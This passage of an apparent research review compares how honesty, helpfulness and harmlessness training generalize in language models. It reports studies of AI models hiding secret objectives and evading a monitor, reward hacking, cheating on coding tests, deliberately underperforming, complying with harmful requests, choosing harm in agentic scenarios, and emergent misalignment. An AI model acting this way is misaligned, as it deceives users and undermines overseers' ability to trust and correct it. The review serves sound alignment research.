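Researchers have since reached a much higher PGR on preferences. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters learned from one with 0.5 billion, on a dataset of chat preferences. In seven days, two human researchers reached a PGR of 23% using methods from earlier work. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as research agents, reached 97% after five more days.

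If that figure holds up, preferences don't have to generalize poorly. But the agents could submit attempts to an evaluation server and keep whatever worked, so some of the gain may be specific to that dataset. Anthropic also reports reward hacking it hadn't anticipated, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the results vanished in production.

All of these experiments tested the student on the same kind of data it was trained on. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, added a change of dataset. They used three datasets of preferences about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, with small Llama and Qwen models as teachers and 8-billion-parameter models as students. After training on one dataset, they tested the student on the others for the same trait. Averaging their results for ordinary training gives these gains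 in accuracy over the teacher, in percentage points:

| Trait | On the training dataset | On the other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| Harmlessness | 1.8 | 1.7 |

Students therefore still outperformed their teachers on unfamiliar data, and for helpfulness their advantage was larger than on familiar data. But the teachers were also tested on unfamiliar data, so outperforming them doesn't show that the students generalized well. On new datasets, students scored about 6.4 points lower than the strong models trained on correct labels, averaged over both traits. Le and colleagues attribute only about 1.2 of those points to the weak teacher. The rest would have remained even if the students had been trained on correct labels from the original dataset.

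Most of the loss therefore comes from moving between datasets, which have their own prompts, response styles and rules for judging. This fits the argument that helpfulness, unlike truth, depends on who is judging. But the datasets differ in so many ways that the judges may explain only a small part of the loss, and there was no truthfulness dataset for comparison.

Le and colleagues' data also shows that PGR can be misleading when the ceiling is barely above the teacher. In one Qwen experiment on harmlessness, the student beat its teacher by only 0.82 points, but PGR was about 1,000% because the ceiling was less than a tenth of a point above the teacher. Comparing PGR between traits is risky unless the gap between teacher and ceiling is reasonably large for both.

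Penalizing the student when its activations moved too far from those of the original pretrained model improved transfer. For a Llama model trained on one helpfulness dataset, the penalty raised the gain on another from 1.5 points to 8.2. Pretrained models apparently have a fairly general representation of helpfulness too, and training on one set of preferences can damage it.

Generalizing across users with different preferences is a harder test. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, point out that most tests of reward models assume everyone has the same preferences. They wrote 1,097 test cases with varied preferences, covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety, and ran 24 leading reward models on them. The best model picked the right response from the candidates only 49.27% of the time. A reward model for truth wouldn't have to account for differing preferences, which may be the strongest reason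 to expect truthfulness to generalize better in everyday use.

### From easy questions to hard ones

People can reliably label easy questions even when they can't label hard ones, so developers might train a model only on the easy ones and hope that what it learns also applies to the hard ones. This is called easy-to-hard generalization, and it's closely related to learning from a weak teacher, except that all the labels are correct.

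Clymer and colleagues had moderate success getting models to generalize from easy examples to hard ones. After training on easy visual puzzles, LLaMA-30B reached 75% on much harder ones. When trained on easy general instructions and tested on hard ones, every method in the table above except CCS also beat the likelier-text rule, with differential elicitation between 16% and 25%. But no method beat that rule when trained on easy programming problems and tested on hard ones.

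Burns and colleagues had a finer measure of difficulty for chess puzzles, which are rated by how often human players solve them. They fine-tuned models only on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they set between 800 and 1,300. The models often improved on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or higher. But on puzzles rated above 2,000 they did about as well as before training, or slightly worse, so training on easy examples had shifted the models toward easy puzzles.

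Large models trained only on easy examples often did well on the language tasks, although accuracy generally rose when the training data included harder examples. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers had GPT-4 rank examples by difficulty and then trained models on the easiest 30%. The models generalized very well, but some of the "hard" examples may not have been hard. GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, and a longer question can be easier because it gives more context.

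Nearly all of these tasks have correct answers, so they show that models can generalize from easy to hard truth-like tasks in some subjects but not in others. They don't include a comparison with helpfulness. Designing one would be difficult because a request can be easy to satisfy but hard to judge. For example, a person can quickly tell that a summary reads well, but needs to read the whole document to know whether the summary leaves out anything important.

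### Twenty-four traits at once

A different approach is to train a model for one trait and see what happens to all the others. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, did this for 24 traits in three models: Qwen3.5-9B, the base model it was made from, and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They brought out each trait in up to four ways:

- a system prompt that described it
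- eight examples in the prompt
- fine-tuning on 50 examples
- reinforcement learning that rewarded it

Another language model scored the responses from 0 to 100 for every trait. The researchers call the change in one trait after eliciting another spillover. To calculate it, they convert each score s to log odds, average over the test questions, and divide the change by the standard deviation σ of that trait's log odds:

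spillover = (average log odds after − average log odds before) / σ,

where log odds = log[q/(1 − q)] and q = (s + 0.5)/101.

If σ is 2 and every response's score rises from 50 to 90, the log odds rise from 0 to about 2.15 and the spillover is about 1.08. On average, spillover onto other traits was about a quarter as large as the effect on the targeted trait.

They then looked for groups of traits that rose and fell together, using factor analysis, a standard technique in personality research. It treats each altered model like a person who has taken a personality test. Three factors accounted for about half of the variation, and they were very similar in all three models. A loading shows how closely a trait follows a factor, with 1 as the maximum:

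| Trait | Factor | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | 1 | 0.86 |
| Sycophancy | 1 | 0.73 |
| Agreeableness | 2 | 0.88 |
| Caring about the user | 2 | 0.83 |
| Honesty-humility | 3 | 0.92 |
| Cooperation | 3 | 0.78 |
| Rule-based ethics | 3 | 0.75 |

The traits closest to honesty, helpfulness and sycophancy each belong mainly to a different factor. Honesty and helpfulness may therefore be separate in models, in which case training for one would do little for the other. Somewhat surprisingly, sycophancy appears closer to boasting than to caring about the user.

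But honesty-humility differs from truthfulness. It comes from a model of human personality, where it covers sincerity, modesty and a lack of greed. A language model could score highly by being modest and fair while getting its facts wrong. Honesty-humility also shares its factor with cooperation, which is arguably a kind of helpfulness, so whether honesty and helpfulness separate depends on which traits represent them. The method itself contributes to the separation by forcing the factors to be uncorrelated, though individual traits can still be related because each may load partly on all three.

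The spillover from fine-tuning is more informative about what training for a trait does. Hunter and colleagues report these averages across the models in which training worked:

| Trained for | Effect on | Spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | Narcissism | −0.59 |
| Narcissism | Honesty-humility | −0.08 |
| Power-seeking | Honesty-humility | −0.04 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.84 |
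| Cooperation | Punitiveness | +0.62 |
| Cooperation | Agreeableness | −0.52 |
| Cooperation | Caring about the user | −0.52 |

Training the models for cooperation made them less caring and more willing to help with harmful requests, although in people one would expect cooperation to go with kindness and a reluctance to do harm. Cooperation and honesty-humility belong to the same factor, so traits that tend to move together don't necessarily make a model safer.

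Some of this would have happened with almost any training. In Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuning on the other traits raised harmful compliance by an average of 0.56 and lowered caring about the user by 0.99. Fine-tuning on examples meant to bring out no particular trait also raised harmful compliance by 0.15 and lowered caring by 0.34. These general changes made the model more like the base model it came from. Fine-tuning on cooperation may therefore have contributed less to the rise in harmful compliance than it appears to in the table, and the fall in caring is no larger than expected from fine-tuning on any other trait.

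Caring about the user was therefore rather fragile in this model, while honesty-humility hardly moved when the researchers trained for narcissism or power-seeking. In people, both traits go with much lower honesty-humility. This is weak evidence that honesty is more robust than helpfulness, because the honesty-humility results come from two kinds of training in several models, while the result for caring about the user is an average over many kinds of training in one model. Training for narcissism may also have little effect on honesty-humility because the test questions give a narcissistic model little chance to boast.

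It's even harder to compare the effects of training for each trait. Fine-tuning for honesty-humility didn't noticeably raise that trait in Qwen3.5-9B, and fine-tuning for caring about the user failed in both Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron. These models were already trained as assistants and may have scored too high to improve much. Both kinds of fine-tuning worked only in the base version of Qwen, with a single run for each.

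The training method also changes what spills over. Spillover from fine-tuning was fairly consistent across models, with a correlation of 0.71, but the correlation between spillover from fine-tuning and from reinforcement learning was only 0.42. Companies use both methods to build assistants, so honesty could carry over well from one stage of training and poorly from the other.

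## How far does training for honesty carry?

Hunter and colleagues tried to train honesty as a broad personality trait, but the trait barely changed in one of their models. Other researchers have trained narrower habits, such as admitting a wrong answer, and then tested the model in situations very different from the training. Most of these tests measure honesty rather than truthfulness.

### From quiz answers to secret objectives

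Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations, two for each of 385 school-level questions. The assistant answered correctly in one and incorrectly in the other. In both, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the assistant replied honestly. They trained the model on both assistant turns, so it learned to make mistakes as well as to admit them.

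Unlike these conversations, the test involved a secret. The researchers gave the model an ordinary task and a hidden objective, and told it to keep the objective confidential. In one of the four tasks, it arranged travel for conference visitors but had to book only American Airlines flights, even though they cost far more. In another, it planned a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside email address. The tasks lasted 20 to 150 turns, and afterwards the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

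They scored the answers with F1, which penalizes both missed objectives and false confessions:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of correct admissions, FP the number of false ones, and FN the number of denials when there was an objective. If a model admits to 97 of 100 hidden objectives and confesses falsely in 1 of 100 ordinary runs, its F1 is 194/(194 + 1 + 3), or 0.98. The fine-tuned model averaged 0.98. The original GPT-4.1 never admitted to a hidden objective, so it scored 0.

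Getting the model to describe the objective was harder. Li and colleagues split each objective into three details. The fine-tuned model revealed between 28% and 100% of them, depending on the task, while the original revealed none. Giving the model an innocent cover story made no difference in three of the four tasks. The model denied more when the researchers began with an open question instead of a multiple-choice one.

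The training changed what the model said when questioned, but the model completed its hidden objectives and evaded a monitor about as often as before.

When Li and colleagues trained the model only on the admissions and supplied the wrong answers as context, it revealed no details in any task. The model seems to need practice at admitting mistakes that it would make itself.

Another variation separates honesty from truthfulness. The researchers collected very hard questions on which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer. One dataset taught the model to call this answer false, which matched the facts, and the other taught it to call the answer true, which matched its apparent belief. The transfer to hidden objectives mostly disappeared with the first dataset and largely returned with the second. Honesty therefore carried over, but training the model to judge its answers truthfully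 had little effect when it believed otherwise.

Li and colleagues think reduced obedience contributed to the fine-tuned model's confessions but wasn't the main cause. The order to keep the objective secret came from the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. When a user's request conflicted with the system prompt, GPT-4.1 followed the system prompt 72% of the time before fine-tuning and 61% after, a drop they traced to the training on false first answers. Their conclusion seems right, because the drop is small compared with the change from no admissions to nearly all, and disobedience doesn't explain why it mattered whether the admissions matched the model's beliefs.

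The bigger limitation is that the model's hidden objective was written in its instructions. A model that had picked up a goal during training might have a stronger reason to hide it, or might be unable to describe it.

### Confessing requires self-knowledge

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI also trained models to confess to misbehavior. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) criticizes both that work and *Spilling the Beans* for training only a single kind of report, such as an admission of error. A sincere model can also describe its own behavior wrongly because it doesn't know why it did something.

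The paper therefore trains self-knowledge directly. It adds a second role to Qwen3.6-27B, the observer, which shares the assistant's weights but answers questions about the assistant in the third person. In about half of its fine-tuning examples, the observer predicts what the assistant will do, such as which words it will begin its reply with. In the rest, the observer answers questions about a reply that the assistant wrote under a hidden instruction, such as to speak like a pirate.

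The researchers then tested whether the observer could detect five kinds of misbehavior. They compared it with asking the assistant directly, and with asking an assistant they had fine-tuned on general examples of honesty. Asking the original assistant gave an average AUROC of 0.776, honesty fine-tuning raised this to 0.864, and the observer reached 0.907. Adding a prompt that called for honest answers brought the honesty-trained assistant up to 0.884. Compared with that version, the observer scored:

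| What the model had to detect | Observer | Honesty fine-tuning with prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a moral judgment to agree with the user | 0.863 | 0.868 |
| Lying when a question has a harmful purpose | 0.814 | 0.835 |
| Cheating on a coding task | 0.985 | 0.965 |
| Claiming to be human, or to have run code | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| Shifting an estimate to suit its values | 0.890 | 0.767 |

The observer's lead comes entirely from the last row. In that test, the assistant might estimate the number of spots on all the world's giraffes, then have to say whether its estimates would shift if a high number meant a donation to a bad cause. A perfectly honest model could fail this test because it has to predict its own behavior. On the other four tests, the two methods were about equally good on average, so general honesty training carried over well to admitting several kinds of misbehavior.

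The size of that transfer depended on the training settings. Across nine versions of honesty fine-tuning, average scores ranged from 0.798 to 0.864, and the weakest version was only slightly better than no honesty training. These results all come from one model, and the coding test had only 40 examples.

The researchers trained only the observer to report on the assistant's behavior, but the assistant's reports on its own behavior also improved, with AUROC rising from 0.776 to 0.892. The reporting ability may have carried over from one role to the other, or the assistant may have started misbehaving in more obvious ways. The AUROC of an outside model that read only the transcripts rose much less, from 0.828 to 0.848, so more obvious misbehavior probably accounts for only part of the gain.

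Training a model to recognize lies may not generalize as well as training it to report its own. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues trained detectors on lies produced by open models in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026). On unfamiliar cases, these detectors barely beat models that were only prompted to detect lies. Larger prompted models often did better than the trained detectors.

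### Rewarding fifteen traits at once

OpenAI has also tried rewarding good behavior in general. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) had a language model write realistic conversations in twelve domains, including health, law and engineering. Each conversation tested one of fifteen "beneficial traits". For example, a health conversation about truthfulness might require the model being trained to correct an unsupported medical claim. These conversations replaced 5% of the data in an otherwise standard run of reinforcement learning. A comparison model received the same amount of training on standard data alone.

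The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 outside evaluations and gained an average of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the changes were statistically significant improvements, and 3 were significant declines. The evaluations, which included MASK, covered deception, cheating on tasks, safety and health advice.

The researchers then used only health conversations and tested the model on subjects other than health. It improved on 17 of 19 evaluations, by 11.3 points on average across the 19. Some of the scores, where higher is better, were:

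| Evaluation | Standard training | With health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Not being deceptive in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The last difference could be due to chance, but the others are statistically significant. The training generalized surprisingly far, since a conversation about medication has little in common with a rigged programming test.

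But it doesn't show that truthfulness carried over, because the model learned all fifteen traits together. They include truthfulness and openness about uncertainty, but also fairness, patience, acceptance of correction and resistance to domination by high-status people. Two of the fifteen, "dense usefulness" and "human-protective helpfulness", are kinds of helpfulness. Any of these traits, or the combination, could have produced the gains.

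Refusals complicate the results further. On the alignment evaluations, the model trained on all the domains refused 23.9% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore looked at cases in which neither model refused, and still found improvements on 19 of 20 tests, with a mean gain of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, seven of those tests measured traits that the training had directly rewarded. Those seven gained 0.199 on average, and the other 13 gained 0.061. The tests closest to honesty gained even less:

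| Test | Gain when neither model refused |
|---|---|
| Deception in written reasoning | −0.003 |
| Deception in tasks with images | +0.011 |
| Scheming | +0.002 |
| Deceptive use of tools | +0.072 |

The drop in deception therefore seems to have come largely from more frequent refusals. A refusal can be the honest response to a task that calls for deception, but it could equally reflect greater caution.

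In a control experiment, the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the beneficial traits. Seven of ten representative evaluations improved significantly when they rewarded the traits, and none did when they rewarded helpfulness. This is weak evidence that helpfulness generalizes worse, because the evaluations covered alignment, health and mental health, and didn't test whether training for helpfulness made the model more helpful elsewhere. The other 95% of the training also used standard data that probably rewarded helpfulness already, so rewarding it in the remaining 5% may have made little difference.

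The gains survived some attempts to undo them. A prompt that called for bad medical advice lowered the comparison model's average score on five health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, but the trained model's only from 0.455 to 0.336. The trained model also resisted later fine-tuning on bad medical advice. But in that test the researchers compared it with a model that had received no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

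### When models learn to say false things

A small amount of bad training data can make a model less honest in other areas. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) mixed bad medical advice into an ordinary instruction-following dataset. When the bad advice equaled 1% of the ordinary data, honesty on part of the MASK benchmark fell by 25% in Qwen2.5-7B but only 8% in Llama-3.1-8B, relative to the original models.

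The two models also differed on DeceptionBench, which looks for cases where a model's reasoning matches its belief but its final answer contradicts it. The deception rates were:

| Bad medical advice, relative to ordinary data | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9% | 25.7% |
| 5% | 25.0% | 21.1% |
| 10% | 26.1% | 26.0% |
| 20% | 26.3% | 23.5% |

In Qwen, deception rose with the amount of bad data, but in Llama it showed no trend. Llama's deception rate was 30.6% with 30% bad data and 26.7% with 50%. Small amounts of bad data can damage a model's honesty, but the extent of the damage probably depends on the model and the test.

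Bad medical advice is both false and harmful, so Hu and colleagues' results don't show which property caused the damage. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) used falsehoods that were unlikely to hurt anyone. They generated wrong answers about math, trivia, cooking and sports, and sorted them into five levels of wrongness. A mild math error might be a slip in the last step of a calculation, while an extreme trivia answer might put the Eiffel Tower in the Gulf of Mexico. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each level and asked it unrelated open-ended questions.

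With the mildest math errors, 4% of the model's answers were misaligned, and with the worst errors more than 60% were. In all four subjects, the model became more misaligned the more strongly it had disbelieved the answers before training. Its general ability mostly stayed the same.

However, answers that are more wrong are also sillier, so a model that learns to put the Eiffel Tower in the sea may be learning to play a prankster. A second experiment compared two sets of training answers that contained the same falsehoods. The researchers took 12 facts that the model firmly believed and produced both sets of false answers about each. For the first set, they told the model to assert the false version and never acknowledge that it was false. For the second, they described a world in which the false version was true. They removed these instructions before training, so the model saw only questions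 and answers.

To measure how much the model still believed the truth afterwards, they used a truth probe:

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false ones) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated text. A positive value means that the model still represents the true version as truer than the one it has learned to assert. With the first set of answers, surviving belief had a correlation of 0.96 with misalignment, leaving out one exception, a fact about Pluto. The second set produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and after training on it most models represented the false version as the truer one.

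This fits what Li and colleagues found with their hard questions. In both experiments, the effect on other behavior depended much more on whether the model's statements matched its beliefs than on whether they were true. A model that comes to believe a falsehood becomes less truthful but not less honest, and its other behavior seems to worsen less.

The weak point is how belief was measured. After the first experiment, the fine-tuned models still preferred the true answers in multiple-choice questions, but a truth probe was less able to distinguish the wrong answers from true ones, so at least one of these measures doesn't directly show what the models believe. Cooney likewise found that many existing models trained to lie can't be shown to believe the opposite of what they say. The two sets of answers also differed enough in wording for a simple word-counting classifier to tell them apart,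 so something other than belief may have affected the results.

### Honesty or good character?

Perhaps all of these methods make a model play a generally good or bad character, with honesty as just one part of it. Jagadeesh and colleagues favor an explanation of this kind, and suggest that a model learns many characters, or personas, in pretraining and that rewarding beneficial traits strengthens a good one.

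A generally better character does not easily explain the result in *Spilling the Beans*. It should have stopped the model from sending the user's location to a stranger, but the model kept pursuing its objectives and only became willing to admit to them. The observer result is even harder to explain this way, because predicting the first words of a reply has no moral content. Both results look more like a habit of accurate self-reporting, which a model can have without being good in other ways.

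The experiments with false and harmful data fit the character explanation better. Training on bad medical advice made models less honest, and training on false arithmetic made a model give misaligned answers to questions unrelated to math. But the change was uneven. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tracked eight persona vectors, and the ones for dishonesty, overconfidence and manipulative scheming moved the most. The model seems to have taken on a particular kind of bad character, one who lies confidently.

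If a single character controlled all of a model's behavior, models that did well on one alignment test should do well on the others. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked this with 13 OpenAI models and 33 evaluations. The average rank correlation between two evaluations was 0.107, which is weak but more than chance would produce. The strongest common factor explained 28.2% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% in randomly shuffled data. After they removed the effect of general ability, tests of deception, factual accuracy and harmful sycophancy were among those that correlated with this factor. The evaluations may therefore share something closer to honesty than to general goodness, although this depends on which evaluations the researchers chose. The three separate factors that Hunter and colleagues found also count against a single good character.

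Training a model to make false assertions may generalize more broadly than training it to report honestly on itself. Many kinds of character, including bad ones, could answer truthfully when asked about a mistake, but far fewer would keep telling people things they know to be false. A model that learns to lie in this way may therefore take on the other traits of such a character.

Training on true but unhelpful answers might have the same effect, but none of these studies tried it. A study could train one copy of a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome when asked where it is, and another copy to say that it is made of iron. Both answers fail the user, but only the first is false. If the second copy became just as misaligned, the cause would be learning to be a bad assistant, and dishonesty would not generalize more than other unhelpful behavior.

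## How far does training for helpfulness or harmlessness carry?

The best-known evidence that helpfulness generalizes well comes from InstructGPT, an assistant OpenAI built from GPT-3. Only a tiny share of its training prompts were about code or in languages other than English, and Ouyang and colleagues generally told labelers to skip anything they weren't qualified to judge. The model still learned to follow instructions in French and answer questions about code.

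Given a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with three more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story. When asked about the purpose of a list in a short program, GPT-3 gave four multiple-choice answers, while InstructGPT gave an explanation that was nearly right.

Ouyang and colleagues picked these prompts as illustrations and didn't measure how often the model succeeded. InstructGPT also often replied in English to instructions in other languages. GPT-3 could already do these tasks with more careful prompting, and it answered the question about the program roughly half the time. So the training probably taught the model to respond to requests by using abilities it already had. If a model represents the same request similarly in French and English, a habit learned in one language should carry over to the other.

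The training carried over less well to correcting mistaken users. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT wrote that some experts think the sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues blame the small number of training prompts with false premises, but the model learned to follow French prompts even though those were rare too.

The training also made InstructGPT better at following harmful instructions. Compared with GPT-3, it wrote less toxic text when told to be respectful, about equally toxic text when given no such instruction, and much more toxic text when told to be toxic.

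Later work suggests that a model can start following instructions after very little or very narrow training. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes an explanation that Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023, the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. It holds that such training mainly teaches a model which format to answer in and hardly changes how it makes decisions.

*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a 2026 study of models trained only to be helpful, found that base models fine-tuned on harmless math transcripts also followed instructions on other subjects. Some of these models also often refused harmful requests, although the transcripts had nothing to do with refusing. The models may have learned both habits from recent pretraining text, which probably contains many conversations with AI assistants.

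### Models trained to comply with everything

Developers train helpful-only models to comply with every request, however harmful. Researchers need them to test for dangerous abilities, because an ordinary assistant may refuse the test tasks. The 2026 study examined three helpful-only versions of Anthropic's Claude and two based on Qwen. The researchers also trained their own from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models, using a mix of math problems and examples of compliance with harmful requests.

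Compliance carried over well between languages. The training was entirely in English, but the models complied with most harmful requests in Chinese. The Qwen models also refused fewer questions on topics the Chinese government considers sensitive, even when the basic training included no such questions.

Most existing helpful-only models seem to have learned something closer to "never refuse" than to "do what the user wants". They still helped with harmful requests when the system prompt told them to refuse, although they obeyed other system prompts. If no training example contains an instruction to refuse, "follow all instructions" and "never refuse" fit the training data equally well.

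Many helpful-only models also validated users' delusions, perhaps because learning not to refuse requests had also taught them not to question statements. Two of the models often said they regretted a harmful answer when asked about it right after giving it. Helpful-only models were also less warm, so training them to be helpful in the narrowest sense had apparently made them less helpful in a broader sense. When a user mentioned a breakup or a death and then asked about something else, ordinary assistants almost always expressed sympathy, while many helpful-only models just answered the question.

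Removing refusals doesn't necessarily make a model candid either. One of the researchers reported that, on questions about sensitive topics in China, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B refused or gave a pro-government answer 93.5% of the time, with pro-government answers making up 72.5%. In a version without the refusal direction, refusals disappeared and pro-government answers rose to 96.5%.

The researchers then tried character training. They wrote a constitution describing a helpful-only assistant and trained models on conversations about it. Some versions also learned from synthetic documents based on the constitution. Compared with plain training for compliance, the results were:

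| Problem | After character training |
|---|---|
| Harmful answers to ordinary questions | Less common |
| Regret about harmful answers | Less common, and very rare with synthetic documents |
| Ignoring an instruction to refuse | Less common |
| Censored or slanted answers from Qwen models | Less common |
| Validating delusions | Still common |
| Deliberately doing badly on arithmetic tests | More common with synthetic documents |

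The models still complied with most harmful requests when they weren't instructed to refuse, so character training fixed several problems without undoing the original aim. But the researchers had to specify behaviors such as obeying an instruction to refuse, because a general description of helpfulness didn't produce them. Even specific training didn't stop the models from validating delusions.

### How far refusals carry

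Refusals carry over less reliably. The Qwen model in Ivanova's experiments refused nearly all harmful requests in English but complied with nearly all of them in Tajik. This result isn't directly comparable to the transfer of compliance from English to Chinese, which appeared to be much better, because Qwen models have seen an enormous amount of Chinese and probably very little Tajik. A model also answers by default, so a weak signal to refuse will look like compliance.

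This default helps explain why refusals can lag behind a model's abilities. Pretraining covers far more languages, subjects and formats than refusal training does, so a model may be able to carry out a request in a setting where it hasn't learned to refuse. More pretraining can widen this gap by making the model capable in more settings, unless refusal training expands too.

Refusal training may also be shallow. Qi and colleagues, cited by Rao and colleagues, found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response. A model trained this way learns how to begin a refusal, but much less about what to do if its response starts differently. A new format could therefore make the model less safe without reducing its ability to help.

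Agentic tasks are harder still, because there may be no harmful request to refuse. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes scenarios deliberately designed so that models could reach their goals only by doing harm. The models consistently chose harm over failure, although they generally preferred ethical options when they had them. Anthropic concluded that safety training at the time did not reliably prevent such behavior. Because of how the scenarios were designed, the results show that this failure can happen but not how often it would happen in ordinary use.

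### Emergent misalignment

Harmful behavior can spread much further than the examples that taught it. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security holes. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to a set of questions unrelated to coding about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. Some answers suggested that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues, who call this emergent misalignment, didn't see it after training on secure code, or on insecure code requested for educational purposes, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

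Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight areas, including law, car maintenance and math, and all eight produced broad misalignment. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones, whereas Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that worse errors caused more misalignment. The results may differ because Wang and colleagues excluded absurd or satirical responses as incoherent, and training on obviously wrong answers produced more of those.

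Later studies have reproduced emergent misalignment at very different rates. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models trained on medical, finance or sports data gave misaligned responses to unrelated prompts 27% to 35% of the time. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) used reinforcement learning on coding tasks that let models cheat. The models often learned to cheat but didn't consistently become misaligned in other ways. One 7-billion-parameter model behaved badly 65% of the time in a test where it could frame a colleague, but only 2.5% of the time on Betley and colleagues' questions.

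Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, made a more systematic comparison, fine-tuning eight open models on 13 datasets. They tested eight kinds of bad behavior and removed test questions on the same subject as the training data. If a model behaves badly at rate r before training and r′ afterwards, they measure the shift as

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

which is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the model now always behaves badly. Some of their results, averaged over the datasets, were:

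| Model | Deception | Hallucination | Sycophancy | Dangerous content | All eight behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Model size didn't clearly predict how far the bad behavior spread. Domingues and colleagues suspect that Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed because their training method reached only part of its unusual architecture. Ministral-3-14B lost about seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be a loss of ability.

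Deception shifted most in seven of the eight models, which suggests that honesty may be more fragile than harmlessness under this kind of training. The formula exaggerates the difference, because models already deceived in 46% to 70% of responses before training. Even allowing for this, deception in Gemma-4-31B rose by roughly 13 to 23 percentage points, while dangerous content rose by about 3 at most.

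### The persona explanation

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation for why the effects of narrow training spread. In its account, models learn many characters in pretraining, post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant, and each training example is evidence about what the assistant is like. People who slip security holes into code are more likely than others to be malicious, so training on such code makes the assistant act more like a malicious person in other situations.

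A simplified calculation shows how strong this evidence could be. Suppose the model initially assigns a 99% chance that the assistant is careful and a 1% chance that it is malicious. A careful assistant writes insecure code 1% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. One insecure answer then multiplies the odds of malice by 50, from 1:99 to about 1:2, and a second raises them to about 25:1. But if the user asked for insecure code to teach a class, both kinds of assistant might write it 90% of the time, and the odds would stay at 1:99. Fine-tuning doesn't literally perform this calculation, but a similar effect would explain why the educational examples seemed harmless.

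Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find a feature inside GPT-4o they interpreted as a toxic persona. Steering toward it made the original model misaligned, while steering away from it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Later, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* described a feature for the ordinary assistant that became weaker after training on bad advice. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the affected models. Strengthening it also made answers clearer and more practical, so helpfulness and harmlessness may partly belong to the same character.

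In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared training on an evil character with training on wrong advice. In models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the evil character spread widely, while wrong advice caused almost no misalignment. The study used Wang and colleagues' wrong answers, so content alone can't determine how far misalignment spreads. However, the evil answers displayed malice directly, so it is less surprising that the models learned it.

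The effect of harmful text also depends on how it is presented. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the same harmful answers in a prompt caused more misalignment as demonstrations for the model to continue than as documents. This fits the persona explanation, since a demonstration suggests how the assistant behaves, while a document may only show what someone else wrote. A commenter on the helpful-only study similarly reported that training on neutral compliance with harmful requests caused much less misalignment than training on enthusiastic compliance.

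### Does harmlessness generalize badly?

A few thousand bad examples can undo a company's safety training, but emergent misalignment doesn't depend on losing that training. Wang and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning on a helpful-only GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Rao and colleagues found that emergent misalignment mostly changed how models answered harmless questions and had little effect on their results on a standard test of harmful requests. A model can therefore keep refusing harmful requests while becoming malicious in ordinary conversation.

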